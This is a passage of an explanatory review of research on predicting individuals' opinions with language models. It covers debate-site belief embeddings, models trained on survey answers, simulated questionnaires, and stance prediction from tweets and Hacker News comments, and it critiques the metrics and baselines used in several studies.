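| Test users excluded from training | 0.567 | 0.566 |
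| Training on earlier debates, testing on later ones | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| At most 100 debates per user | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| At most 5,000 debates per category | 0.571 | 0.570 |
| No political debates | 0.600 | 0.599 |

The test with excluded users comes closest to applying the method to a new person. Its macro F1 of 0.566 is 6.6 points above chance (0.5), compared with 9 points in the original test, so roughly a quarter of the advantage is lost. Some of that loss probably comes from removing what the encoder had learned about particular people, but this test also averaged only 1,392 users, who may differ from those in the larger test.

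Removing the political debates slightly improved the score, so the encoder was not relying only on them. But debates about religion remained, and these are among the easiest to predict.

None of these conditions removed near-copies of the test propositions from a user's history, a step Malone and colleagues took in their prompting study. The 0.590 figure therefore probably overstates how well the encoder predicts opinions on unfamiliar questions.

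### Which votes are easier to predict

Accuracy rose almost steadily with the length of the user's voting history, but most users had short histories, which lowered the overall score. Votes on religion, philosophy and science were easier to predict than votes on sports, games, music and joke debates. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between Democrats and Republicans, Christians and atheists, or men and women.

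Accuracy also depended on how scattered a user's earlier views were. Lee and colleagues measured this with the effective radius, roughly the typical distance between a user's statements and their average:

$$r_g=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \vec b_i-\vec u\rVert^2}$$

Someone with two statements 10 apart has an effective radius of 5, because each lies 5 from the midpoint. Among users with similar numbers of votes, those with a larger radius were harder to predict. In the version without political debates, accuracy was about one percentage point lower for each additional unit of radius. The estimates for excluded users and for later debates were similar in size, but they were based on only about a thousand users each and were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

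The strongest pattern involved the distances from the user to the two opposing statements. Predictions were better when the closer statement was very close and the other was far away. Lee and colleagues combined the two distances into one measure, which they called relative dissonance:

$$d^*=\frac{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}{d_{\min}}$$

If the two statements are at distances of 20 and 26 from the user, relative dissonance is (26 − 20) / 20 = 0.3. If the distances are 12 and 30, it is 1.5. When relative dissonance was near 0, users chose the closer statement about half the time. That share rose roughly in a straight line as relative dissonance increased, and approached 100% near 1.5.

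A straight line from 50% accuracy at a relative dissonance of 0 to 100% at 1.5 gives about 60% at 0.3. On that line, an overall accuracy of 59% corresponds to an average relative dissonance of roughly 0.27, so the farther statement is usually only about a quarter farther away than the closer one. Near-certain predictions must therefore be fairly rare.

Opinions far from a user's record are hard to predict partly because the user's distances to two opposing statements can't differ by more than the distance between those statements. If the statements are 15 apart and the closer one is 30 from the user, relative dissonance can be at most 15 / 30 = 0.5. In the data, accuracy fell to about 50% when the user's average distance to the two statements reached roughly 33.

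Average relative dissonance also had a correlation of 0.921 with macro F1 across debate categories. Categories with more training debates were more predictable too, but that correlation was weaker, at 0.585. When Lee and colleagues limited the size of the largest categories, the correlations were 0.818 for relative dissonance and 0.578 for category size. So the large number of religious debates on the site does not fully explain why opinions on religion are easy to predict.

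### Dissonance or confidence?

In psychology, cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with new information. Lee and colleagues say they use "dissonance" broadly, to mean the distance between a user and a belief. But they also describe their measure as quantifying cognitive dissonance, and conclude that people tend to choose the belief that causes them less dissonance. The data can't support that conclusion, because nobody measured how any voter felt.

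Machine learning has an almost identical measure that makes no reference to psychology. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a "trust score" for judging whether a program has put an example in the right category. They divided the example's distance from the nearest other category by its distance from the predicted one. If the user takes the place of the example and the two opposing statements take the place of the categories, the trust score becomes

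$$\frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}}=d^*+1$$

Jiang and colleagues found that high trust scores identified correct classifications with high precision, often better than the classifier's own confidence did. The score was less useful in spaces with many dimensions, and how well it worked depended on the space used to measure distances. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses the score to estimate how highly a classifier ranked the correct answer.

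Any distance-based predictor whose distances carry some information should produce a rising line, because it is more likely to be right when one option is much closer than the other. Training had also placed views close together because the same people held them, so "users choose the closer belief" largely means that users vote like others with similar records. They may do so because inconsistency makes them uncomfortable, or because they share a church, a party or a news source.

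Lee and colleagues found the same relationship among Democrats and Republicans, and among Christians and atheists, and took this as evidence that relative dissonance affects the groups in the same way. But a good confidence score should also work equally well across groups, so the finding doesn't favour the psychological account.

Other researchers define dissonance by conflict among a person's own beliefs. *New model for predicting belief change* (2022) describes a study in which Jonas Dalege and Tamara van der Does of the Santa Fe Institute estimated how much discomfort people felt from holding conflicting beliefs about a topic. They used these estimates to predict who would change their mind about a contentious scientific issue after seeing evidence.

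In *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026), a simulated person's beliefs are links between concepts, with strengths from −1 to 1. Three linked concepts conflict if the product of their links is negative. For example, a person might feel attached to a party (0.8), associate it with a policy (0.9) and dislike that policy (−0.5). The product is −0.36, so the three beliefs conflict. Dissonance in the model depends on the average product over all groups of three linked concepts.

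Relative dissonance does not capture this kind of conflict. A person with consistent views and a person with clashing views can have the same average vector, and so the same relative dissonance on every new proposition. To test the psychological account, researchers would have to measure people's discomfort separately and see whether it predicts their choices better than the distances alone.

Relative dissonance is still useful as a measure of confidence. A researcher filling gaps in a survey could keep only the predictions with high values and leave the other answers blank. The remaining predictions would be more accurate, but there would be few of them, mostly on subjects such as religion where people's records are already informative.

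### What averaging loses

An average can misrepresent someone whose views fall into separate groups. On a simplified map, the horizontal position runs from conservative to liberal and the vertical position shows the subject. A churchgoing socialist might have half their statements at (−10, 3), conservative on religion, and half at (10, −3), liberal on economics. The average of these is (0, 0), where the person has no statements.

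Now suppose a new debate is about religion, with the believer's answer at (−10, 3) and the atheist's at (10, 3). Both lie the same distance from the average:

$$\sqrt{10^2+3^2}=10.4$$

Relative dissonance is 0, so the method gives no basis for choosing between the two answers, even though the person's votes on religion all favor the believer's answer. Choosing the answer closest to any single earlier statement would give the right result, because the believer's answer coincides with an earlier statement, while the nearest one to the atheist's answer is 6 away.

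The problem is that averaging gives every earlier vote the same weight. For any new statement *b*, the average squared distance to the user's earlier statements is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \vec b_i-\vec b\rVert^2=\lVert \vec u-\vec b\rVert^2+r_g^2$$

The effective radius is the same for both answers, so it doesn't affect which one is closer. Choosing the answer nearer to the average vector is therefore equivalent to comparing each answer with all the earlier statements and weighting them equally. A vote about tax or football counts as much as a vote about God, even when the new question is about God.

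This could also explain the lower accuracy among users with scattered views. Lee and colleagues write that these users are more likely to choose the belief farther from their earlier ones, which suggests a difference in how people decide. But the method would fail for the churchgoing socialist, whose effective radius is 10.4, even if that person were completely predictable on both subjects. Both explanations could be partly true. Researchers could test them by repeating the predictions with only the most relevant earlier statements and seeing whether the accuracy gap shrinks.

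A similar problem arises in recommendation systems, because one person may like several unrelated kinds of things. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) groups each Pinterest user's actions into clusters and represents the user by several vectors, which worked significantly better than using one. *Mixture-of-tastes Models for Representing Users with Diverse Interests* (2017) also gives each user several vectors, weighted by their relevance to the item being ranked. Its models ranked items better than versions with one vector per user.

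For belief prediction, a similar method could rely mainly on a person's earlier votes on religion when the question is about religion. It might improve results for people with long records, but the average user in the Debate.org test had fewer than 11 earlier votes, and dividing so few into clusters would leave little evidence in each.

### Criticism and later methods

Steel and Ruths (2026) criticise the belief space in *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models*. They argue that results from a niche debating site do not readily generalise to a larger population, and that embedding models make the space's dimensions hard to interpret. They also object that Lee and colleagues and Introne both assume, without testing it, that the system of beliefs is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

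Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one mostly American site and assumed that the belief space is stable. An encoder trained on debates from before 20 October 2015 still reached an accuracy of 0.574 on debates from then until September 2018. This gives some reassurance, but it shows only that the learned links remained somewhat useful for about three years. Steel and Ruths found that their own data, posts by Canadian politicians and influencers from 2022 to 2026, were not stationary. Someone using the belief space today would need to check it against recent opinions.

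Steel and Ruths use a more transparent method. They give each public figure *m* a position *z* that changes over time, and model the stance on issue *j* as

$$f_{mj}(t)=\mathbf w_j\cdot\mathbf z_m(t)+b_j$$

The weights *w* show how strongly each dimension affects each issue, and *b* is the issue's general level of support. This makes the dimensions easier to explain, but Steel and Ruths included only issues with at least 400 posts. Unlike the belief space, their method cannot place a new proposition from its wording.

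Blair and colleagues changed the training examples by having language models write opinions on political and social issues and turn them into rewritten triplets in which wording and opinion conflict, like those in their test. Training on just 750 of these triplets raised Sentence-T5-XL's accuracy on similar rewritten triplets from 48.3% to 80.0%, and on people's actual preferences between statements from 65.2% to 68.6%. They stopped training early because an encoder that fitted these examples too closely would learn to favor different wording regardless of opinion.

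These scores are not comparable with Lee and colleagues', because each person had already written about the topic under discussion, so the encoder did not have to link positions on different issues.

Blair and colleagues did better still, at 77.6%, with the projection they fitted to votes on each topic. It needed only about 50 labelled triplets from a topic to outperform the retrained encoder. They suggest that people's preferences have one component shared across topics and another that can be learned only from votes on the topic itself. If the same is true of debate votes, the belief space lacks useful information when it predicts an opinion on a new proposition, and collecting even a few other people's votes on that proposition could help.

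## Training text-generating models on survey and poll answers

Blair and colleagues found that even a few votes on a topic helped them predict other people's preferences on it. Surveys are useful for measuring this effect because thousands of people answer the same question. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model on the General Social Survey and found that it predicted a person's answer much less accurately when nobody else had answered the question than when other people had.

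### Missing answers and unasked questions

An answer is missing when a survey put the question to other people but this person skipped it or was never given it. An unasked question has no answers from anyone. Some questions fall in between because a survey asked them in some years but not in others. For example, the General Social Survey began in 1972, but the same-sex marriage question that Kim and Lee use as an example has answers only from 2006 to 2018.

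People who run surveys often want answers to questions they didn't ask. *Aplaud* (2026) describes organisations that keep old survey data and later think of another question, when asking the same people again would be expensive or impossible.

A later revision of Kim and Lee's study covers 3,699 questions and 68,846 people surveyed between 1972 and 2021. They reduced every answer to one of two options, so "strongly agree" and "agree" count as the same. They ran three tests, hiding about a tenth of the data in each. The first hid individual answers, to test how well the model fills in answers a person didn't give. The second hid all the answers to a question from a given year, to test predictions for years when the question wasn't asked. The third hid every answer to a question, to test predictions for questions that were never asked.

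The system uses Alpaca-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, which training left unchanged. The model only converts a question's text into numbers, which a small trained layer reduces to a list of 50. Each respondent also gets a list of 50 numbers. These start out random, and training adjusts them until they help reproduce the person's answers. The survey year has a third list. Further trained layers combine the three lists into a probability that the person gives the positive answer.

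The system learns 50 numbers from a person's earlier stances and uses them to make its prediction, whereas a prompted model would receive the stances as text. The system can't make a personal prediction for someone new until it has fitted these numbers to some of their answers.

Kim and Lee mainly report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive answer above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They compared their model with matrix factorization, which also learns a short list of numbers for each person and each question but ignores the wording of the questions.

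| What the model had to predict | AUC | Accuracy | AUC, matrix factorization | Accuracy, matrix factorization | Estimated public support within 5 points of the real figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 0.868 | 78.3% | 0.856 | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| Answers from a year without the question | 0.862 | 77.6% | 0.807 | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| Answers to unasked questions | 0.701 | 64.8% | – | – | 17.5% |

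The language model made almost no difference in predicting missing answers. It helped more when a whole year of answers was missing, but the size of the advantage is unclear because another table in the study gives AUCs of 0.829 and 0.728 for the same comparison. Matrix factorization can't predict answers to unasked questions because it learns about a question only from people's answers to it.

The AUCs make the model look better at telling people apart than it is. Kim and Lee pooled the answers to all questions, so a model can score well above 0.5 just by giving high probabilities on questions where most people say yes. When they shuffled the respondents' numbers, so that each prediction used the wrong person's number, the AUC for absent years fell from 0.857 to 0.720. A model can therefore reach at least 0.720 on that task without correct information about the person. The equivalent figure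 for unasked questions is probably lower, because the model also has to estimate how many people say yes to them, but Kim and Lee do not report it. Their benchmarks also lack a majority baseline to compare with the 64.8% accuracy.

### Why unasked questions are harder

Suppose the model has to predict whether someone supports legalising marijuana. If the training data include other respondents' answers to that question, the model can learn how many people support it and which other opinions are common among those who do. Otherwise, it must infer both from similarly worded questions.

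The choice of language model matters much more for predicting answers to unasked questions than for filling in missing answers. Replacing Alpaca with RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, lowered the AUC from 0.701 to 0.573 for unasked questions, but only from 0.868 to 0.860 for missing answers. Alpaca is itself an early model, and a current one might do better.

Relying on wording also makes the model prone to confusing opposite statements, as untuned encoders do. In the test with absent years, the AUC was 0.797 for "i consider myself pro-choice" but 0.388 for "i consider myself pro-life". The second score is well below 0.5, which means the model tended to rank people who call themselves pro-life below people who do not. This would happen if Alpaca represented the two statements similarly and the training data contained too few answers to correct the error.

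Answers to questions that were never in the survey may be even harder to predict. Kim and Lee chose the hidden questions at random, so close variants often stayed in the training data. For example, the survey has two versions of the same-sex marriage question, whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.990. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their test does not cover subjects absent from the survey. Prompted models can also depend on having a similar question. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) found that three LLMs mostly predicted withheld answers better than a program that used the person's answer to the most similar question. In one of their two surveys, this advantage disappeared when the models were given few of the person's other answers.

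Kim and Lee also compared their system with prompted models on the 2018 survey. Their system predicted 67.2% of answers to unasked questions correctly. GPT-4o reached 70.3% when the prompt contained the person's demographics and the ten answers most correlated with the one it had to predict. Kim and Lee call the two approaches roughly comparable, but the comparison unfairly favors GPT-4o, because finding the ten most correlated answers requires other people's answers to the target question, which don't exist if the question is unasked. GPT-4o got 64.4% right with ten randomly chosen answers and 63.8% with demographics alone. Both of these prompts could be used for a new question, and the trained system beat the better one by nearly three points. Its lead was larger for missing answers, where it got 78.7% right and even the best prompt got only 70.3%.

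Training the language model itself improved predictions very little in a small trial by Kim and Lee. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The AUC for unasked questions rose from 0.671 to at most 0.678, and results on the other two tasks hardly changed.

The model predicted answers more accurately for strong partisans than for independents, for people with more education and income than for those with less, and for White respondents than for racial minorities. Matrix factorization, which uses no text, showed similar gaps, so biases in the language model's training text are unlikely to be the main cause. The gaps could arise because some people's opinions are less closely connected to one another, as Converse's account would suggest, or because few members of some groups took part in the survey.

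### Training on one opinion and testing on others

If a language model has learned from ordinary text which opinions go together, training it to express one opinion should also change its answers on other subjects. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs* with Llama-2-7B-chat and the OpinionQA polls.

Zhang and colleagues started with a known opinion, such as the positive position on climate change, and had Llama produce several responses on that topic. A second model, trained on online arguments that people had rated for stance, scored how strongly each response supported the opinion. They then trained Llama on the highest-scoring response and repeated the process for three rounds. This method is called rejection sampling because it discards all but the best responses.

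They then asked the trained model about 20 other topics and compared its answers with those of real people who held the known opinion. The table shows the similarity when the known opinion was about climate change, and the averages over all five topics they used for known opinions (climate change, gun control, birth control, gay marriage and religion).

| Known opinion | No information | Opinion in the prompt | Trained on the opinion |
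|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, positive | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Climate change, negative | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Average of five positive opinions | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Average of five negative opinions | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Zhang and colleagues write that prompting brought the model closer to people "in all circumstances", but in their own figures, similarity falls from 0.40 to 0.38 for the negative climate position. Training improved similarity for all ten opinions.

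The training rewarded statements about climate change and never used people's answers on the other 20 topics. If it still moved the model's answers on those topics towards those of people with the same climate opinion, the model had probably learned the links between the topics earlier. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion, which is plausible, but they did not rule out a simpler explanation. Training on opinionated text might make a chat model answer all poll questions more like a person, for instance by choosing neutral options less often. The model would then become more similar to people on both sides of the climate question. A better test would be whether the model trained on the positive climate position also became less similar to people who hold the negative one.

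The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues define similarity as

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

where *N* is the number of possible answers and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the answer scale one set of answers must move to match another. Giving every option the same probability can never score below 0.5 on this formula, because the average distance to even the most extreme answer is only half the length of the scale. Yet they report 0.27 to 0.35 for that strategy, so they must have calculated the published scores in some other way. Their method of reading the model's opinion from the first word of its answer also agreed with the full written answer in only 69 of 100 cases they checked.

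These scores measure how well the model matches groups of people who share an opinion, not how well it predicts individuals' opinions. Each round of training also produces a model of everyone who holds one opinion, whereas one person's record contains many opinions. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues put three known opinions in the prompt and trained the model to match people's answers. They trained and tested it on different topics. Similarity was 0.76 for the most common quarter of combinations of opinions and 0.64 for the rarest. As with simulated survey respondents, people with unusual combinations of views seem to be the hardest to represent.

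### Calibration

Earlier tests found that prompted models often get the direction of a link between opinions right and exaggerate its strength. Training on real answers can correct this, because it penalises a model for putting too little probability on answers that people actually give. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to match how demographic and political groups had answered 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. The training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

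$$D=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where *p* is the share of the group that chose answer *k* and *q* is the model's probability for it. Suppose that 60% of a group agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 60% has a divergence of 0. At 70%, the divergence is only 0.02, but at 95% it is 0.56.

Suh and colleagues then tested the models on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Llama-3-70B's average Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.160 with the best prompt and 0.096 after training. Giving every option equal probability scored 0.208, and fresh samples of real people from the same groups scored 0.033. Prompting closed about a quarter of the gap between the uniform guess and the human samples, and training closed almost two thirds. The trained model had not seen these questions, so training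 on enough varied questions helps with new ones, at least when predicting the answers of groups.

A researcher can also train a model on individuals' answers, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does with Qwen3-14B. If 60 of 100 people with the same profile agree, the usual training loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a 60% chance of agreeing. Those predictions are well calibrated, but the model needs more information than the shared profile to predict which people will agree.

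Training may not make simulated people as varied as real ones. Kim and Lee found that their system underestimated how much opinions differ within demographic groups. This may be partly because they first rounded each probability to a yes or a no. If everyone in a group has a 60% chance of agreeing, rounding counts them all as agreeing.

### Coherence within one person

A simulation can match the total for every question and still give individual people implausible combinations of answers, because the totals don't show which answers belong to the same person. Suppose half of a population is satisfied with life, half is happy, and these are the same people. A simulation could match both totals while making every satisfied person unhappy.

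Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, developed FullRespondent-LLM (FR-LLM), a method that trains two models. The first learns to predict how often people with a given background choose each answer to a single question. The second learns from complete questionnaires, with the questions in random order, to predict each answer from the person's background and their answers to the preceding questions. It then generates 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person.

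The generated questionnaires hang together, but their totals may be wrong. FR-LLM corrects the totals by choosing some questionnaires more often than others, without changing any answers inside them. The new probability of a questionnaire *y* is

$$Q(y)\propto P(y)\prod_j w_j(y_j)$$

where *P* is its original probability and *w* is a weight for each answer to each question *j*. For example, suppose that 60% of the generated people say yes to each of two questions, but the single-question model estimates that only 50% should. Multiplying a questionnaire's probability by 0.775 for every yes, then rescaling, gives the right totals.

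| Answers to the two questions | Generated, out of 100 | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 50 | 40 |
| No to both | 30 | 40 |
| Yes, then no | 10 | 10 |
| No, then yes | 10 | 10 |

Exactly half now say yes to each question, and about 80 of the 100 still give matching answers. Drawing each answer independently from the corrected totals would leave only 50 people with matching answers.

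Huang and colleagues tested FR-LLM on a 21-question values scale from the European Social Survey and on 12 questions about teachers' confidence in their work. They held out some questions, some countries, or both. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's results on the hardest test, which used new questions in new countries. The errors are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 when two distributions are identical. "Related answers" is the error when each person's answers to all the questions that measure one trait are compared as a set.

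| Method | Values, single questions | Values, related answers | Teachers, single questions | Teachers, related answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.311 |
| Training on single questions | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.159 |
| Training on questions in a fixed order | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| FR-LLM | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

Models trained on single questions did well on the totals, but their answers were not related to each other as real people's answers are. Huang and colleagues also compared Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer questions about the same trait. In this test on the values scale, the average error in alpha was 0.378 after single-question training and 0.078 for FR-LLM. FR-LLM had the lowest error for related answers in every combination of the two surveys, two language models and three kinds of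 test.

Most of the gain in consistency came from training on whole questionnaires. In the values test with new questions but familiar countries, the alpha error was 0.363 with single-question training and 0.076 with whole-questionnaire training. Reweighting left the alpha error almost unchanged at 0.078, but it reduced the error in the totals from 0.027 to 0.024 and in the related answers from 0.028 to 0.022.

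Learning which answers go together may also take fewer respondents than learning how common each answer is. With 1,000 training respondents instead of 28,268, FR-LLM's error for related answers rose only from 0.021 to 0.022, while its error for single questions more than doubled, from 0.024 to 0.054. The comparison is rough because the two versions had different test groups.

The questions about each trait resemble one another, so some of this coherence is just the model answering similar questions similarly. FR-LLM also had the lowest error when Huang and colleagues compared answers across pairs of traits. In the hardest test, its error on the values scale was 0.123, versus 0.160 for single-question training. But neither the values scale nor the teachers' questions cover contested political issues, so the study can't show whether this training would correct the exaggerated links between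 political opinions that other researchers found in simulated respondents.

In these tests, FR-LLM received people's backgrounds but none of their real answers, so it generated plausible people rather than predicting the answers of particular ones. In a further test that came closer to individual prediction, Huang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on FR-LLM's simulated questionnaires, then used it to predict a real person's answer to each question from their demographics and other answers. Its average log loss (lower is better) was 1.421, compared with 1.411 for the same kind of model trained on real questionnaires and 1.79 for giving all six options equal probability. The simulated questionnaires therefore contained most of the relationships among demographics and answers that this simple model could use.

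FR-LLM's whole-questionnaire model has already learned to predict each answer from the same person's earlier ones, so it could probably make such predictions directly if given real answers in place of the ones it generates. Huang and colleagues did not try this, but other researchers have trained models on individuals' histories in online discussions.

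## Predicting positions in real online discussions

Surveys and debate sites record an opinion as a choice between fixed answers. In most online discussions, people write comments instead, so a researcher has to infer from the text both a person's past opinions and their position on the new issue.

### Posts that do not mention the issue

Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind of prediction on 1,000 Twitter users who had posted in 2020 about Donald Trump, mask-wearing and racial equality. They inferred each user's stance on these three targets from the hashtags in the user's tweets about them. They then gave 50 of the user's other tweets, which contained none of the targets' keywords or hashtags, to GPT-4o and asked whether the user supported or opposed each target.

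GPT-4o either read all the tweets together and gave one answer, or judged each tweet separately, in which case the more common answer was used. For comparison, Loh and colleagues trained simpler classifiers on half of the users and tested every method on the other half. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supporters and the share of opponents that a method classifies correctly. A method that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

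| Target | GPT-4o, tweets together | GPT-4o, tweets separately | Best simpler classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.760 |
| Racial equality | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.709 |
| Wearing masks | 0.680 | 0.674 | 0.599 |

Reading the tweets together worked best for every target. Most tweets reveal little on their own, and Loh and colleagues suggest that the relevant ones help the model interpret the ambiguous ones. Judging tweets separately worked badly for Trump because it was biased towards "against". The F1 scores imply that this method found fewer than half of his supporters. Using the training users to choose a better cut-off for the vote reduced the bias.

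The F1 scores also show why masks were the hardest target. Even when GPT-4o read the tweets together, it answered "support" for more than three quarters of the users, although only half were supporters. It recognised about 95% of the supporters but only 40% of the opponents. "Support" may have been its default answer when the tweets gave no clear sign.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of tweets. With 10 or 20 tweets that didn't mention the target, GPT-4o did about as well as with tweets that did. A tweet without the keywords can still be about politics, which makes this result less surprising. In one example for Trump, the user complains that the Republicans have "opened the biggest can of worms in history". Everyone in the dataset had also tweeted about all three targets, so they were willing to make their views public.

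Loh and colleagues used a dictionary of moral language to look for signs that the tweets revealed deeper values. They found significant links only with views on racial equality, and the strongest correlation was −0.16. They could not tell whether extra tweets help by gradually adding information or by making it more likely that one of them reveals the person's opinion.

A later study suggests that a few revealing posts provide most of the information needed to infer a person's politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether Debate.org and Reddit users were Democrats or Republicans, and rate its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. For Reddit texts on non-political subjects, its macro F1 was 0.606 when it judged each text alone, and 0.799 when the study combined only the highest-confidence guesses for each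 user. On Debate.org, this method scored 0.685 using only 30% of users' texts, about the same as a confidence-weighted average of all their texts (0.682).

Religion was the most revealing non-political subject on Debate.org, with a score of 0.742, while sports, music and films revealed much less. But the Reddit users came from two partisan communities where other members had approved of their comments, and a party label is easier to predict than a position on a single question.

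### Several positions in one discussion

*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces STANCE-BENCH, a benchmark built from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It has 2,499 prediction tasks from 500 users across 414 discussions. Each discussion has its own list of 4 to 10 candidate positions, about six on average. The model must predict which of these positions a user will take, given that the user comments.

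GPT-5.5 identified each discussion's central question and drafted the list of positions without seeing the test users' comments. It then used those comments to assign each user a position and to check that the list covered what the users had said. Zhao and colleagues audited the annotations but give no figure for how often people agreed with the labels, so some predictions counted as errors may be correct.

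For each of the user's eight most recent labelled discussions, the prompt gives the question, the position the user took, the positions they did not take and what they wrote. It also includes the title of the new discussion and some of its comments, but none by the 500 users. The model writes the comment it expects from the user and names a position. With a single attempt, which Zhao and colleagues call direct generation, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on 27.5% of the 781 test tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 24.5% and Qwen3-8B on 26.9%.

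These figures are not comparable with the 58% that small models averaged on Debate.org, where there were only two possible answers. Random guessing from lists of this length is right only about 17% to 20% of the time. The models did better, but some of their success may come from picking popular positions. Zhao and colleagues do not report a baseline that always picks the most common position in a discussion, so the scores alone can't show how much the models learned from users' histories.

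Macro F1 is also less stable here than in the earlier tests. It treats each position in each discussion as a separate class, and the test set has 497 classes for 781 tasks. Most classes therefore contain only one or two people, so a few changed predictions can noticeably move the average.

### Does the model use the right person's history?

Including several users from the same discussion helps separate knowledge of the person from knowledge of the topic. Suppose five users comment, and two take position A, two take B and one takes C. A model that ignores their histories has the same information about all five. If it predicts the same position for everyone, it can be right about at most two. To do better reliably, a model has to use their histories to tell them apart.

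Researchers can also replace a user's history with someone else's while keeping the discussion and the correct answer the same. If accuracy doesn't change, the history probably helped only by showing what typical users of the site are like. If accuracy falls, this suggests the model was using evidence about the particular person.

However, another person's history usually covers different subjects, and that alone could lower accuracy. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a different task, where a model sorts news articles into 15 categories using up to six earlier articles from the user's profile.

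| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Articles from other users, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
| None, with a model trained to work without one | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but the user's own history was only 2.3 points better than no history. Most of the drop therefore came from the random history making predictions worse than they would have been with no history. In a separate test on users absent from the training data, the user's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, too little to rule out chance.

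Giving a model the wrong person's history does not always hurt its performance. In *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents, models did about as well with a random user's history as with none, and substantially better with the correct user's history. The effect of swapping in another person's history is therefore easiest to interpret alongside a score with no history and a score with a similar person's history.

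### Making several attempts

In programming and mathematics, language models often do better when they use more computation while answering, for example by making several attempts and choosing the best. Zhao and colleagues adapted six methods of this kind. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent.

| Method | Model calls | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
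| One answer (direct generation) | 1 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 26.9 |
| Four answers, most common position wins | 4 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 27.5 |
| Four answers, model picks the one that best reflects their agreement | 5 | 27.3 | 24.6 | 27.8 |
| Four answers, tested against statements about the expected comment | 9 | 27.8 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| One draft, revised against a checklist | Up to 5 | 26.4 | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Four different answers in one reply, most probable wins | 1 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.6 |
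| Four answers based on different hypotheses, most common position wins | 6 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 22.4 |

None of the methods helped much. The only one that improved Flash's accuracy got two more of the 781 predictions right, using nine times as many calls. Running a program shows whether it works, but there is no such test for a predicted opinion, so the model has only its own judgement to choose between its answers.

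Taking the most common answer works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ. Here the wrong ones also agreed, a failure that Zhao and colleagues call incorrect consensus. Flash's four attempts contained 1.29 different positions on average, so all four matched in at least 71% of the tasks. The correct position appeared among them only 33.9% of the time, so no method of choosing between the four could have scored higher.

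Asking for four different answers in one reply raised this share to 73.2%. Flash gave each answer a probability, but the one it rated highest was correct in only 34.8% of the cases where the correct position was present. Multiplying the two figures gives the method's overall accuracy:

$$0.732\times 0.348=0.255$$

Zhao and colleagues call this selection failure and conclude that wider exploration left a substantial opportunity unused. The opportunity is probably smaller than it looks, because Flash named nearly four different positions from lists of about six. Four positions drawn at random from such lists would include the correct one about 67% to 81% of the time, so the high figure may mostly reflect how much of the list the answers covered. When the four include the correct position, a random choice among them would be right 25% of the time. Flash was right 34.8% of the time, but this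 was not enough to make up for the weaker answers it had added for variety.

The method based on different hypotheses had the additional problem that Flash's four answers usually had no most common position. All four named different positions in 765 of the 781 tasks, and the tie-breaking rule chose the first answer in 774 tasks.

### Training on people's comments

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to reproduce users' real comments, followed by the position each comment took. Under the same generation settings, fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 27.8% to 19.5%.

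Zhao and colleagues describe the problem as response overfitting. The average loss on validation data, which measures how badly the model predicts the text of people's responses, fell from 4.35 to 2.51 after one pass through the training data. It had risen to 2.67 after the third pass, although the training loss kept falling. But overfitting from too many passes can't be the whole explanation. They trained the model three times and used the version from each run that best predicted positions on the validation data. Two of these versions came from the end of the first pass, when the model was best at predicting the text of responses.

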